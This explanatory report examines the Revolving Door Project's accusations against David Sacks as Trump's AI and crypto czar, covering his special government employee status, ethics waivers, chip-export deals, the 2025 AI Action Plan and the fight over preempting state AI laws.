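# The Revolving Door Project on David Sacks and tech-industry influence over Trump's AI policy

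## The Revolving Door Project and its case against David Sacks

The Revolving Door Project (RDP) is a progressive American watchdog group that tracks ties between government officials and private industry. Its name refers to the movement of people between government posts and the industries those posts affect. RDP regularly criticizes David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served until March 2026 as President Donald Trump's "AI and crypto czar", formally the White House Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. The group accuses Sacks of shaping federal AI policy to suit an industry in which he held hundreds of investments, and of continuing to shape it after he gave up the title.

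### The group behind the accusation

Jeff Hauser founded RDP in 2015 and is still its executive director. According to his RDP biography, he previously ran political media and other communications work at the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions. He started the project inside the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a left-leaning Washington think tank. The Forward, a Jewish American newspaper, reports that RDP originally aimed to push Hillary Clinton, whose supporters expected her to win in 2016, toward progressive appointments. After she lost, RDP turned to pressing Democrats in Congress. The think tank still hosted the project in November 2021, when the Hewlett Foundation gave $100,000 for a year of RDP's work. RDP's fiscal sponsor is now the Goodnation Foundation, which means the project operates under Goodnation's legal and tax status.

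On its *About Us* page, RDP says its purpose is to scrutinize executive branch appointees so that they serve the public rather than corporate power or their own careers. It has since expanded to cover the courts, the news media and some state officials. RDP is openly left-wing. It calls the economy "rigged" and wants a "corporate crackdown" across the whole government. It also believes that policy depends heavily on who is appointed, which is why so much of its output is profiles of individuals.

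RDP relies mostly on desk research. Its staff collect financial disclosures, donation figures, press reports and career histories, and arrange them into profiles and running lists that RDP calls trackers. The group explains its method most fully in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), which lists senior Biden appointees who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. Researchers judged seniority by title and scope of work, checked each career against professional biographies and government records, and found more than 100 such appointees. RDP's profiles of Sacks don't include a comparable explanation of how they were researched.

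The Biden list also shows that RDP scrutinizes Democrats. In September 2026 RDP attacked OpenAI's hiring of Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer's daughter. Some mainstream Democrats have resented Hauser for years for investigating their party's prospective appointees.

### Sacks and his time in the White House

Sacks made his first fortune as the founding chief operating officer of PayPal, the online payments company. According to RDP's longer profile, *David Sacks*, eBay bought PayPal in 2002 for an estimated $1.5 billion, and Microsoft paid $1.2 billion in 2012 for Yammer, a workplace social network that Sacks had founded. He later co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm with stakes in AI, defense and crypto companies, and became more widely known as a co-host of *All-In*, a podcast on technology, business and politics.

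Sacks came late to supporting Trump. After the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, he said that Trump had "disqualified himself" from national office, according to a TIME passage quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Selection of an "AI Czar" Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest*. By the summer of 2024, he had hosted a fundraiser at his San Francisco home and spoken at the Republican National Convention. The fundraiser raised $12 million, with tickets at up to $500,000 a couple, and Sacks gave another $400,000 himself, according to RDP's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026).

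The main dates of his government service are these:

- **December 5, 2024.** Trump named Sacks AI and crypto czar. Lai and Lowenkron (2024), in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, reported that Trump also promised him the leadership of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside advisers.
- **January 2025.** In his first week in office Trump signed executive orders on crypto and AI, with Sacks at his side.
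- **March 25, 2026.** The White House announced the members of PCAST, with Sacks and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as co-chairs.
- **March 26, 2026.** Sacks disclosed in a Bloomberg Television interview that his time as czar was over, and an official confirmed it to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*.
- **October 2026.** Trump named Jay Clayton, who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in his first term, as the next czar.

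RDP treats the council post as a new role that Trump gave Sacks as he left, but Trump had promised him the council in the December 2024 announcement, more than a year earlier.

Sacks describes his job as czar in milder terms than RDP does. In a Washington Post interview carried by the NZ Herald, he said he was "a bit of a bridge" between Silicon Valley and Washington and drew on decades of experience in technology to advise on innovation policy.

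### What RDP has written about him

RDP was mocking Sacks well before he had a government job. In *Celebrating A Year Of All In* (2024), a February 9 newsletter, Henry Burke called the hosts of the All-In podcast "tech dufuses" and accused them of helping to cause the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, then begging the Federal Reserve to protect deposits. Burke also disputed Sacks's claim that official job figures concealed a recession, pointing out that the figures Sacks thought contradictory use different definitions of employment. RDP's complaint at this stage was that Sacks was a bad economic pundit with a large audience, not that he had conflicts of interest.

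The next few pieces contain little about Sacks. *Graft And Scams Rule The Republican Party. Let Them Have It* (2024), published in July, is about the crypto industry's drift toward the Republicans and mentions him in passing as a Trump supporter. Once he was in office, RDP profiled him in a few bullet points in *Oligarchs and the Trump Admin* (2025), dated April 8. *How Crypto Is Buying DC One Revolver At A Time* (2025), published on June 18, is a long list of people who have moved between government and crypto firms, and it gives Sacks a single, misleading line. The line places him among the appointees with the most glaring crypto conflicts because he "reportedly" had over $200 million in crypto before his appointment. It omits that he and Craft Ventures had sold holdings worth that much, which RDP's later pieces do mention. The newsletter of December 3, 2025, *Reclaiming an Abundant and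 Democratic Future in the Age of AI*, is about data centers and their energy use, and Sacks appears only in a photo caption.

RDP published its full case against Sacks, *David Sacks' Dangerous AI and Crypto Track Record*, on April 14, 2026, nineteen days after he left. It reviews his whole period as czar and ends with a list of RDP's earlier work "on Sacks." Including the crypto list and the December newsletter there makes the group's scrutiny of him in office look heavier than it was.

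On July 9, 2026, RDP launched its AI Villains tracker. Its stated aim is to identify the people "in and around the administration" who are responsible for what RDP considers a colossal waste of resources on AI. In the accompanying newsletter, *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026), Fletcher Calcagno argued that Trump's own pronouncements do not explain his AI policy and that understanding it requires looking at the experts around him. Sacks comes first in the newsletter, ahead of Kratsios, Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and others. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, covered the launch. By September RDP had added to the tracker the heads of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin and several Pentagon officials.

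The word "villains" is typical of RDP's tone. In the April review, RDP compares the AI industry to an "irremovable tumor" on the American economy and warns Democrats never to take Sacks back. The July profile of him, *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), includes no answer from Sacks to the charge of conflicting interests. None of this makes the facts wrong, but RDP has likely chosen and arranged them to support its case against him.

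### The crypto charges

Much of the April review concerns crypto. RDP holds Sacks responsible for several favors to the industry: the Strategic Bitcoin Reserve of March 2025, a government holding of bitcoin that RDP says benefits only crypto investors; the GENIUS Act of July 2025, which set federal rules for stablecoins (tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar); and the end of enforcement cases against the crypto companies Binance, Ripple and Coinbase. The detailed objections to the GENIUS Act, including its weak safeguards against money laundering, come from the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform. The link to Sacks is reasonably good for legislation, since an AFP profile carried by SpaceDaily also credits him with shepherding a crypto bill. The link is thin for enforcement, because the Securities and Exchange Commission, which dropped the cases, has its own chair, and RDP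 cites no instruction from Sacks. RDP's list also includes the closure of the Justice Department's crypto unit, which Senator Murphy's office blames on Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general and a crypto investor. RDP does document that Sacks called the GENIUS Act a "massive win" and the gutting of the federal consumer finance agency his "personal favorite" of the administration's actions.

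### Three claims that can be checked

RDP's case on AI mixes accusation, policy disagreement and sarcasm. Without the last two, it comes down to this:

1. **Sacks's employment status let him keep conflicting interests.** He was a special government employee, a temporary official under looser ethics rules than regular staff, and the White House gave him written permission to work on matters that could affect his own investments.
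2. **He steered policy toward what the industry wanted.** RDP points to the White House's AI strategy of July 2025, to looser controls on chip exports, and to the push for federal preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law.
3. **Leaving the post did not end his influence.** Sacks still co-chairs PCAST, and RDP says he is "still directing" the White House's AI agenda.

Most of RDP's evidence on conflicts came from others. The New York Times went through Sacks's financial disclosures and counted 708 technology investments, and RDP credits the newspaper for that figure. RDP also says he had 449 AI investments without crediting anyone, but Gizmodo attributes that count to the Times as well, and adds that a spokesperson denied to the newspaper that Sacks had conflicts. A group of lawmakers opened the inquiry into whether he had worked more than the 130 days a year that his status allowed.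 RDP brings these findings together and argues that they amount to an abuse of the status itself.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NPR that Sacks's judgment was a "bigger problem" for him than Sacks's investments (Michigan Public, 2025). He worried that nobody in the group around Sacks was dealing with the risks of AI. Sacks could have acted in good faith even if that criticism is right, and a conflict of interest would still be a conflict even if every policy turned out well.

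RDP bases its account of policy partly on public documents and relies on others for the policies' effects. It cites the research institute Data & Society on how federal subsidies, loan guarantees and land sales encourage data centers, the economist Jason Furman's estimate that data center investment produced nearly all US growth in the first half of 2025, and an NBC poll in which 26% of Americans viewed AI positively. RDP itself makes the link from those effects to Sacks, and this is the weakest part of its argument. For example, it lists the suicide of Sewell Setzer among the harms to children under Sacks's AI policy, but Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot company Character Technologies in October 2024, before Sacks had any government post.

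RDP is also inconsistent about who shaped the policy. It calls Sacks a co-author of the July 2025 strategy, yet its tracker describes Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, as the "primary author". It says Sacks wrote the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, while its newsletter of the same day cites a Bloomberg report that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz influenced the contents. These statements could all be true, but they suggest that Sacks was one of several people who shaped the policy, which is a smaller claim than RDP usually makes.

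RDP relies more on its own research for the claim that Sacks still has influence. For its May 2026 piece on PCAST, the staff compiled the business interests and political donations of the council's members and counted 12 of the 13 as technology executives or venture capitalists. This shows who serves with Sacks on the council, but not how much Trump listens to it. RDP also writes that in May 2026 Sacks, Musk and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg "reportedly" talked Trump out of an executive order on the most advanced AI models. That would be more direct evidence of influence, but RDP offers no evidence of its own that it happened.

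## Special government employee status, ethics waivers and Sacks's investments

RDP's first claim, that Sacks's employment status let him keep conflicting interests, conflates two separate permissions. As a special government employee (SGE), Sacks could remain a partner at Craft Ventures and receive money from the firm while he worked for the president. He also needed ethics waivers to make policy that affected his own investments, and the White House gave him two.

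### What the law allows

Section 202 of Title 18, the federal criminal code, defines a special government employee (SGE) as someone who performs "temporary duties" for the government on no more than 130 days in any 365 consecutive days. The work can be full-time or intermittent, paid or unpaid.

The main privilege of special government employees (SGEs) is that they can accept outside pay. Section 209 bars regular federal employees from accepting a private salary for their government work, but the ban doesn't apply to SGEs, so Sacks could stay on as a general partner at Craft.

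The conflict-of-interest ban in section 208 applies to special government employees. Officials commit a crime if they take part "personally and substantially" in a matter that they know will directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner or an outside employer. Prosecutors don't have to show that the official made money. The ban covers "particular matters", which can include a single contract, a lawsuit or a rule for one industry, but not policy so broad that it affects everyone.

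Section 208(b)(1) allows the official responsible for an employee's appointment to waive the restriction for an interest the employee has fully disclosed. The official must first determine in writing that the interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of the employee's services. Regular employees can get this waiver too, so Sacks could in principle have kept his investments without being an SGE, though keeping his job at Craft would have been much harder.

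### The crypto waiver

White House counsel David Warrington signed the crypto waiver on March 5, 2025. The Lever, an investigative news site, quotes its key passage, which waived any conflict Sacks had over "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". In ethics law, "general applicability" refers to measures for a whole industry, such as a stablecoin bill, and excludes a contract or an enforcement case involving a named company. The Lever's term "blanket" waiver is therefore slightly too strong, because the waiver did not clear Sacks to work on a case against a firm he still partly owned.

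By then, Sacks and Craft had sold most of their crypto. Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, put the sales at more than $200 million, of which at least $85 million belonged to Sacks personally. The remaining holdings were mostly stakes in private companies, which are hard to sell. Weiss reported that BitGo, which stores crypto for institutions, made up about 2.5% of Sacks's assets, and Lightning Labs, which builds payment software for bitcoin, about 1.1%. His private crypto stakes totaled under 3.8% of his investment assets, which Warrington reasoned was too little to affect Sacks's work.

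Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, challenged that reasoning in a letter of May 5, 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She pointed out that nobody outside the government could verify the percentages, because Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public. She also asked for the total value of his assets, which matters because a small share of a very large fortune is still a lot of money. For every $1 billion of assets, 3.8% is $38 million. Federal rules let the official granting a waiver consider the dollar value of the interest and the importance of the employee's role, as well as the interest's share of the employee's wealth. The dollar value and the importance of Sacks's role both make the case for his waiver weaker than the percentage suggests.

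Warren also asked whether Sacks had finished selling his crypto holdings and whether he had acquired anything new. On March 5 he was still selling three holdings, and he had money in two investment vehicles, the Beldore Fund and AL Venture, that already held digital assets or might buy them later.

### The AI waiver

Axios (2025) reported that the White House posted the AI waiver memo online on Friday, June 13. The waiver is often dated to that month, but the counsel's office may have signed it earlier. According to Axios, Sacks was selling his stakes in developers of the largest AI models and in the biggest data center operators, including Elon Musk's xAI and Meta. He also sold his stake in Amazon.

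Sacks kept much more in AI than in crypto. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public found that he and Craft still had over 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI. In effect, he kept his startup investments after selling his stakes in large technology companies, and the waiver let him advise the president on AI while he held those investments.

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. She compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". The comparison is fair in one respect, since a valid waiver removes the threat of prosecution for the work it covers. But Congress authorized such waivers by statute, and Warrington gave a reason for the crypto one. Clark's claim that waivers this sweeping are highly unusual is easier to defend.

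### Who approved them

Sacks says the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules across the executive branch, cleared him. *Trump's AI adviser faces questions over use of position to advance* (Allyn, 2025) airs a clip from his podcast in which he says, "They're the ones who concluded that I did not have any conflicts."

This is hard to reconcile with the crypto waiver. Warrington acknowledged in it that Sacks would be able to affect the value of his own investments, and someone without a conflict doesn't need a waiver. Warrington also wrote that the White House had consulted the ethics office, but that "ultimately, the waiver decision is within the sound discretion of the agency", meaning the White House itself. The consultation doesn't show that the ethics office approved the waiver, and two months later Warren was still asking the office what it had recommended.

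The office had also lost some of its independence. Trump had fired its Senate-confirmed director a month before the crypto waiver. An Office of Government Ethics records log lists Doug Collins, who was also Trump's secretary of veterans affairs, as acting director from February 10, 2025. By May the acting director was Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. The office's staff therefore worked for a member of the administration that wanted the waivers.

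Sacks also says in his defense that the job "cost me a lot of money" because he had to sell promising investments. He may well be right. Regular officials who sell assets to comply with ethics rules can defer the capital gains tax, but Congress excluded SGEs from that benefit. Even so, those losses wouldn't rule out his standing to gain from the investments he kept.

### Counting to 130

On September 17, 2025, Warren and seven other members of Congress wrote to Sacks asking whether he had exceeded his 130-day limit. In the letter, released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), they calculated that he would have reached day 130 on May 29 if he had worked every calendar day since the inauguration, and on July 25 if he had worked every business day. They counted September 17 as the administration's 167th business day. RDP counts 165 business days to that date and another 127 before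 he left in March 2026, for a total of 292.

The 292 business days that passed while Sacks was in the post do not show that he exceeded the 130-day limit. The limit applies to a period of 365 days, and he was in the post for about 430. More importantly, the ethics office counts a day as worked only if the government pays the SGE for it or the SGE does more than trivial work that day.

Sacks said in December 2024 that he wanted to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. Craft later said he was splitting his weeks to stay under the 130-day limit. Half of a year's roughly 250 working days is 125. When he left after fourteen months, Sacks said he had "used up" his time. If that means he worked 130 of the 292 business days RDP counted, he stayed within the limit by working for the government on about 45% of business days, or a little over two days a week.

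An even split, though, leaves only five days a year to spare. If Sacks had spent six of his California days, or six Saturdays, on White House calls and email that amounted to more than trivial work, he would have been over the limit. It is hard to believe that the president's lead adviser on two fast-moving industries kept his official work to half the week that strictly, and this is a better reason for suspicion than the number of months he served.

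Working more than 130 days would not automatically have been a breach. Under the ethics office's guidance, the agency makes a good-faith estimate in advance of how many days an SGE will work, and one who unexpectedly exceeds 130 keeps the status for the rest of that 365-day period. The agency would breach the rules if it appointed someone as an SGE while expecting the person to work longer. The lawmakers hinted at such a breach by citing a report that a White House colleague had said Sacks had "no intention of leaving", but he could stay in the job for years and still work under 130 days in each.

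The lawmakers asked for a list of every day Sacks had worked, the name of whoever was keeping count, and an account of any official business he did from California, all by October 1, 2025. RDP's April 2026 review cites neither a reply nor a record of his days. Warren had already complained in May 2025 that Sacks had not answered her March 6 letter about his crypto holdings. According to the lawmakers, the White House said it counted only the days on which he did work as czar. That is the correct rule, but without the records, outsiders cannot tell whether the White House followed it.

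### The New York Times investigation

The question of Sacks's conflicts of interest got far more attention on November 30, 2025, when The New York Times published "Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends". Five reporters examined Sacks's investments, most of them held through Craft, and produced the counts that RDP later used, including the 449 investments with ties to AI. According to Fortune (2025), they concluded that Sacks "has positioned himself to personally benefit" from his government role.

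A count of holdings supports the more careful claim that Sacks "positioned himself" to benefit, but not the headline's claim that he "is benefiting". It doesn't show how much each stake is worth or which policies would affect it. "Ties to AI" is also a loose category, since by 2025 it could include a large share of all software startups.

A venture investor with money in hundreds of companies still has a stake in policy. Venture funds typically earn most of their returns from a few companies that grow enormously, and nobody knows in advance which ones will. A policy that helps the whole AI sector improves the odds for every AI startup in the portfolio. Sacks therefore had a financial reason to favor the sector, even if no single company mattered much to him.

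While the reporters were still working on the story, Sacks hired a defamation law firm to write to the Times, and he accused the newspaper of having "willfully mischaracterized or ignored the facts". *NYT piece on SF tech mogul provokes wave of anger*, an SFGate article, describes him spending the day of publication resharing complaints about the Times from powerful friends. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, wrote that he had "never seen him sharper or more necessary", but the Times had not questioned Sacks's ability. The newspaper stood by its reporting.

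Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cited the investigation in calling on Sacks to resign, but he stayed in the post for almost four more months. Its statement, carried by Common Dreams, said that SGE status exempted him from "key financial disclosure requirements and anti-corruption laws". The claim about disclosure is reasonable, since Warren could not get his form. The claim about anti-corruption laws is too broad, because the main one, section 208, applied to him until the White House waived it.

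### Chip sales to the Emirates and China

AI chip exports are a good test of the conflict claim because the Revolving Door Project names specific decisions. In its July 2026 profile, the group says that Sacks negotiated a deal in May 2025 allowing the United Arab Emirates to buy 500,000 AI chips from American companies, including Nvidia. It also calls him "instrumental" in a deal to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell AI chips to China, which reversed restrictions dating from Trump's first term and the Biden years. Sacks has defended exports as a way to keep other countries using American technology instead of Chinese.

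As evidence of a conflict, RDP writes that Sacks had money in "the company that builds Nvidia chips" and in "other AI companies". It doesn't name the manufacturer, though the description fits TSMC of Taiwan. It also doesn't give the size of the stake or the dates he held it. The size matters because ethics rules exempt small holdings in listed companies, up to $25,000 in a single company for an industry-wide matter. A larger stake would be a real conflict, since more orders for Nvidia mean more work for its manufacturer. RDP also doesn't argue that the deal fell outside his AI waiver, which it would need to do to allege a breach of the law.

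The connection to the "other AI companies" is weaker. RDP names one AI company among Craft's investments, Replit, which makes a coding tool. A startup like that uses computing power but doesn't sell chips, so it would not obviously profit from half a million chips going to the Gulf.

RDP also notes that the Emirati deal came weeks after the controller of the country's sovereign wealth fund put $2 billion into World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. If that payment influenced the deal, it would be a serious scandal about Trump's finances, but RDP doesn't report that any of the money reached Sacks.

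The China decision has created even less opportunity for profit. Washington had lifted its restriction on the chips, but Beijing was still blocking Chinese companies from buying them when RDP published its profile in July 2026. The sales that might have benefited Nvidia's suppliers had not followed.

RDP has a plausible case that Sacks worked on chip policy while he had investments in the chip industry. It has not shown that he gained from either decision, or that he would have advised differently without the investments. Section 208 keeps officials away from decisions in which they have a financial stake, partly because motives are hard to prove. By waiving it, the White House left the public to judge Sacks's motives with very little evidence.

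### RDP's objection to the status itself

The Revolving Door Project (RDP) has a deeper objection to Sacks's SGE status, which would apply even if he had kept perfect records. In its April 2026 review, RDP argues that SGE rules depend on good faith, because SGEs largely monitor their own compliance with the 130-day limit and no mechanism exists for removing one who stays too long. RDP also believes the status was meant for narrower work, such as that of a scientist who sits on an advisory board, attends meetings and helps write reports. Sacks influenced policy at every agency that deals with technology, AI or crypto. RDP's profile adds that he made policy, whereas an SGE would normally help carry it out.

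Some of this is custom rather than law, since Section 202 limits how long an SGE may work but not how much power the person may have. RDP is also slightly wrong about who counts the days. Under the ethics office's guidance, the agency shares that responsibility with the employee. That adds little protection in this case because the agency was the White House, which appointed Sacks, counted his days and waived his conflicts.

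The way Sacks got the status supports RDP's view. Warren's May letter cites December 2024 reports that Trump's team scaled back the czar's role because Sacks wouldn't divest from Craft or become a full-time employee. If those reports are right, the role was part-time so that Sacks could keep his job at Craft, not because the government needed only part-time advice.

Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury have proposed the SGE Ethics Enforcement and Reform Act. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025), the bill would have made Sacks's financial disclosure public and forced him to stay out of more matters that affect his investments. It would also have required the ethics office to approve any White House waiver. Under current law, the White House only has to consult the office and can overrule it.

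## The AI Action Plan and the effort to override state AI laws

RDP's second claim is that Sacks steered AI policy toward what the industry wanted. Its main evidence is two White House documents, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the National Policy Framework of March 2026. Both favor light regulation, but only the Framework asks Congress to override state AI laws.

### What the plan contains

On January 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order giving his advisers 180 days to write an AI strategy. The administration invited public comments and received more than 10,000, according to *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, a favorable analysis by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The White House published the strategy on July 23 as the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

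Much of the plan is deregulation. The White House told agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI. It also ordered a review of every investigation the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened under Biden, in case any would "unduly burden AI innovation". Lai (2025) reported in *White House Unveils Sweeping AI Action Plan to Boost Development* that the White House proposed faster permits and looser environmental standards for data centers. It also wanted federal agencies to use far more AI.

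Some provisions were less welcome to AI companies or irrelevant to their profits. The government would buy language models only from developers whose systems were free of "top-down ideological bias", and it would pay for research into why models behave as they do.

The plan is milder on state laws than its reputation suggests, and it does not include a request for Congress to override them. Under the plan, agencies that award AI funding should consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. But the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The White House did not define "burdensome" or "prudent", which left officials plenty of discretion.

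The AI Action Plan uses the word "smother" in a complaint about bureaucracy at both the state and federal levels. In its July 2026 newsletter, RDP wrongly says Sacks warned in the plan that failing to preempt state law would "smother" American innovation.

In their March 2025 comments, OpenAI and Google both asked for federal law to override state rules on advanced models and for legal protection for training AI on copyrighted work. The plan included neither, but it did include the support for energy infrastructure and government use of AI that they had also requested. This considerable overlap is weak evidence that the industry dictated the plan, because an administration already committed to deregulation would have liked many of the same ideas.

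### Who wrote the plan

RDP calls Sacks and Michael Kratsios co-authors of the plan. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, names a third author, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also acting national security adviser. The National Law Review also describes the three men as primarily responsible for the plan.

RDP elsewhere credits Dean Ball with drafting most of the plan. Ball was then an adviser in the White House science office, which Kratsios runs, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. These accounts are compatible because senior officials routinely put their names to documents their staff write, so "co-author" is a fair description of Sacks's formal role. His conflict of interest would be the same whether he wrote the plan or only approved it.

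The Revolving Door Project hasn't identified any provision that came from Sacks rather than from Kratsios, Rubio or Ball, which it would need to do to show that he steered the plan rather than agreed with it. His most visible personal connection to the plan is that his podcast, *All-In*, co-hosted the launch event.

### The moratorium of 2025

Congress was fighting over state AI laws before the plan existed. In spring 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing them into a large budget bill. The Senate Commerce Committee, under Ted Cruz, instead wanted to withhold federal broadband money from states that regulated AI. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI safeguards, describes both versions.

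Supporters of the Senate version said it put only $500 million of new money at risk, but the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, argued that the wording probably applied to the whole $42.5 billion broadband program. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, co-sponsored a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years, then turned against it. She said that until Congress passed federal protections for children and privacy, "we can’t block states from making laws that protect their citizens." On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

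Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) describes the plan's language on state funding, published three weeks later, as a nod to Cruz's failed attempt. Nearly every senator had therefore voted on preemption before the plan came out, which undermines another of RDP's claims, that the Action Plan and the Framework moved preemption to "the front of the national conversation".

### The December 2025 order

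The White House next tried to act without Congress. A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked on November 20, 2025, and the administration appeared to pause it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Congress again failed to pass a moratorium. On December 8 Trump and Sacks announced on social media that an order was coming, and Trump signed it on December 11. Populists in Trump's own movement tried and failed to reshape it at the last minute, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025).

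The full text is public as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its main provisions are these:

- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws.
- **A list of targets.** The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and refer some of them to the task force.
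- **Money.** States with laws on that list would lose access to part of their broadband funding, as far as federal law allowed. Agencies would also consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- **Federal rules.** The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a disclosure standard for AI models that overrode state ones, and the FTC would explain when its ban on deceptive practices did the same.
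- **Legislation.** Sacks and Kratsios would draft a proposal for Congress to preempt conflicting state laws. It could not propose overriding lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state government's own use of AI.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so most of the effort to override state AI laws depended on courts and agencies with uncertain powers. Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* argues that the FCC has no authority over AI companies, and that no state has a law forcing models to alter truthful answers, which is the kind of law the FTC was supposed to address.

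RDP's profile of Sacks credits him with writing the order. The official text names no drafter, but it gives Sacks a role in all six sections that set out the government's actions. Agencies had to consult him on lawsuits, the list of state laws, grants, and the FCC and FTC measures, and he was to help write the bill. The leaked draft also attracted attention for the power it would have given him, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws* (2025), which carried an article from The Verge. This makes it very likely that Sacks shaped the order, but not that he wrote it alone.

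The evidence of industry influence is mixed. The most direct is the Bloomberg report, cited by RDP, of Andreessen Horowitz's influence on the contents. RDP also cites a former White House official's claim that the firm's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, can veto any AI proposal. That would be extraordinary, but the claim rests on one unnamed person's account. RDP notes that OpenAI wrote in favor of preemption shortly before Trump signed the order. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, went to the White House to discuss a memo on preemption and US-China cooperation. The timing shows very little, because OpenAI had been asking for preemption since March and the draft order had already leaked in November. Lehane's visit shows that OpenAI lobbied the White House on preemption, but not that it affected the order's text.

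### The National Policy Framework and child safety

The White House released its proposal for Congress on March 20, 2026, six days before Sacks disclosed that he was leaving. The four-page *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep their general laws against fraud and consumer harm, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. They could not regulate how companies develop AI, or penalize a developer when someone else used its model to break the law. Under the proposal, Congress would not create a new AI regulator.

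Sacks said the Framework left states room to protect children from chatbots. RDP calls this a "gross mischaracterization", because the Framework protects only "generally applicable" child-safety laws and, RDP says, encourages Congress to "penalize" states that pass new ones.

RDP is right about the first point. A generally applicable law, such as a ban on child sexual abuse material regardless of how it was made, covers everyone. A law written specifically for chatbots may not qualify. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* explains that courts would have to decide whether to judge a law's generality by its wording or its purpose, and that the White House gave them no guidance. Trump's December order exempted "child safety protections" without requiring them to be generally applicable, so the Framework offers states less than the order seemed to promise.

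RDP is wrong about the second point. The Framework contains no penalties for states. Preemption makes a state law unenforceable but does not punish the state for passing it, and Congress would override only laws that impose an undue burden, so a modest chatbot law might survive. RDP also omits the new duties the White House proposed for AI services that minors are likely to use, including age checks and features to reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation. Sacks's assurance was too confident, but RDP exaggerates when it calls it a "gross mischaracterization."

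A later case strengthens RDP's concern. In August 2026 the Justice Department backed Elon Musk's xAI in its challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The law protects adults as well as children, but the case shows that the administration was willing to oppose a state law against one of the least defensible uses of AI. The child-safety exemption in the December order would not have stopped the department, because it limits only the proposal to Congress, not lawsuits.

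### Congress and the courts in 2026

Members of Congress have since drafted bills that would preempt some state laws and replace them with federal duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft on June 4, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave laws on the use of AI in place. The draft would preempt a California law requiring developers to summarize their training data, and it would replace the safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

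In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers that broke the bill's safety rules could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The sponsors introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It also has a Republican sponsor and Trahan among its cosponsors, and would set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

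By September, Senate negotiators were considering a much tougher bill than the light federal standard that Sacks and the White House had proposed in March. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would override state AI laws, but it would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of unsafe models. They had not published the text.

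By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a national standard. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and will take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

The legal campaign against the states has also been more limited than the order suggested. In Minnesota, the Justice Department filed a Statement of Interest, which gives a court the government's view of someone else's case, rather than suing the state, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). A federal judge was still considering whether to suspend the nudify ban when the filing became public in August. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado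 had already repealed its law when the administration targeted it again in July. Trump had attacked the state's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" by name in the December order.

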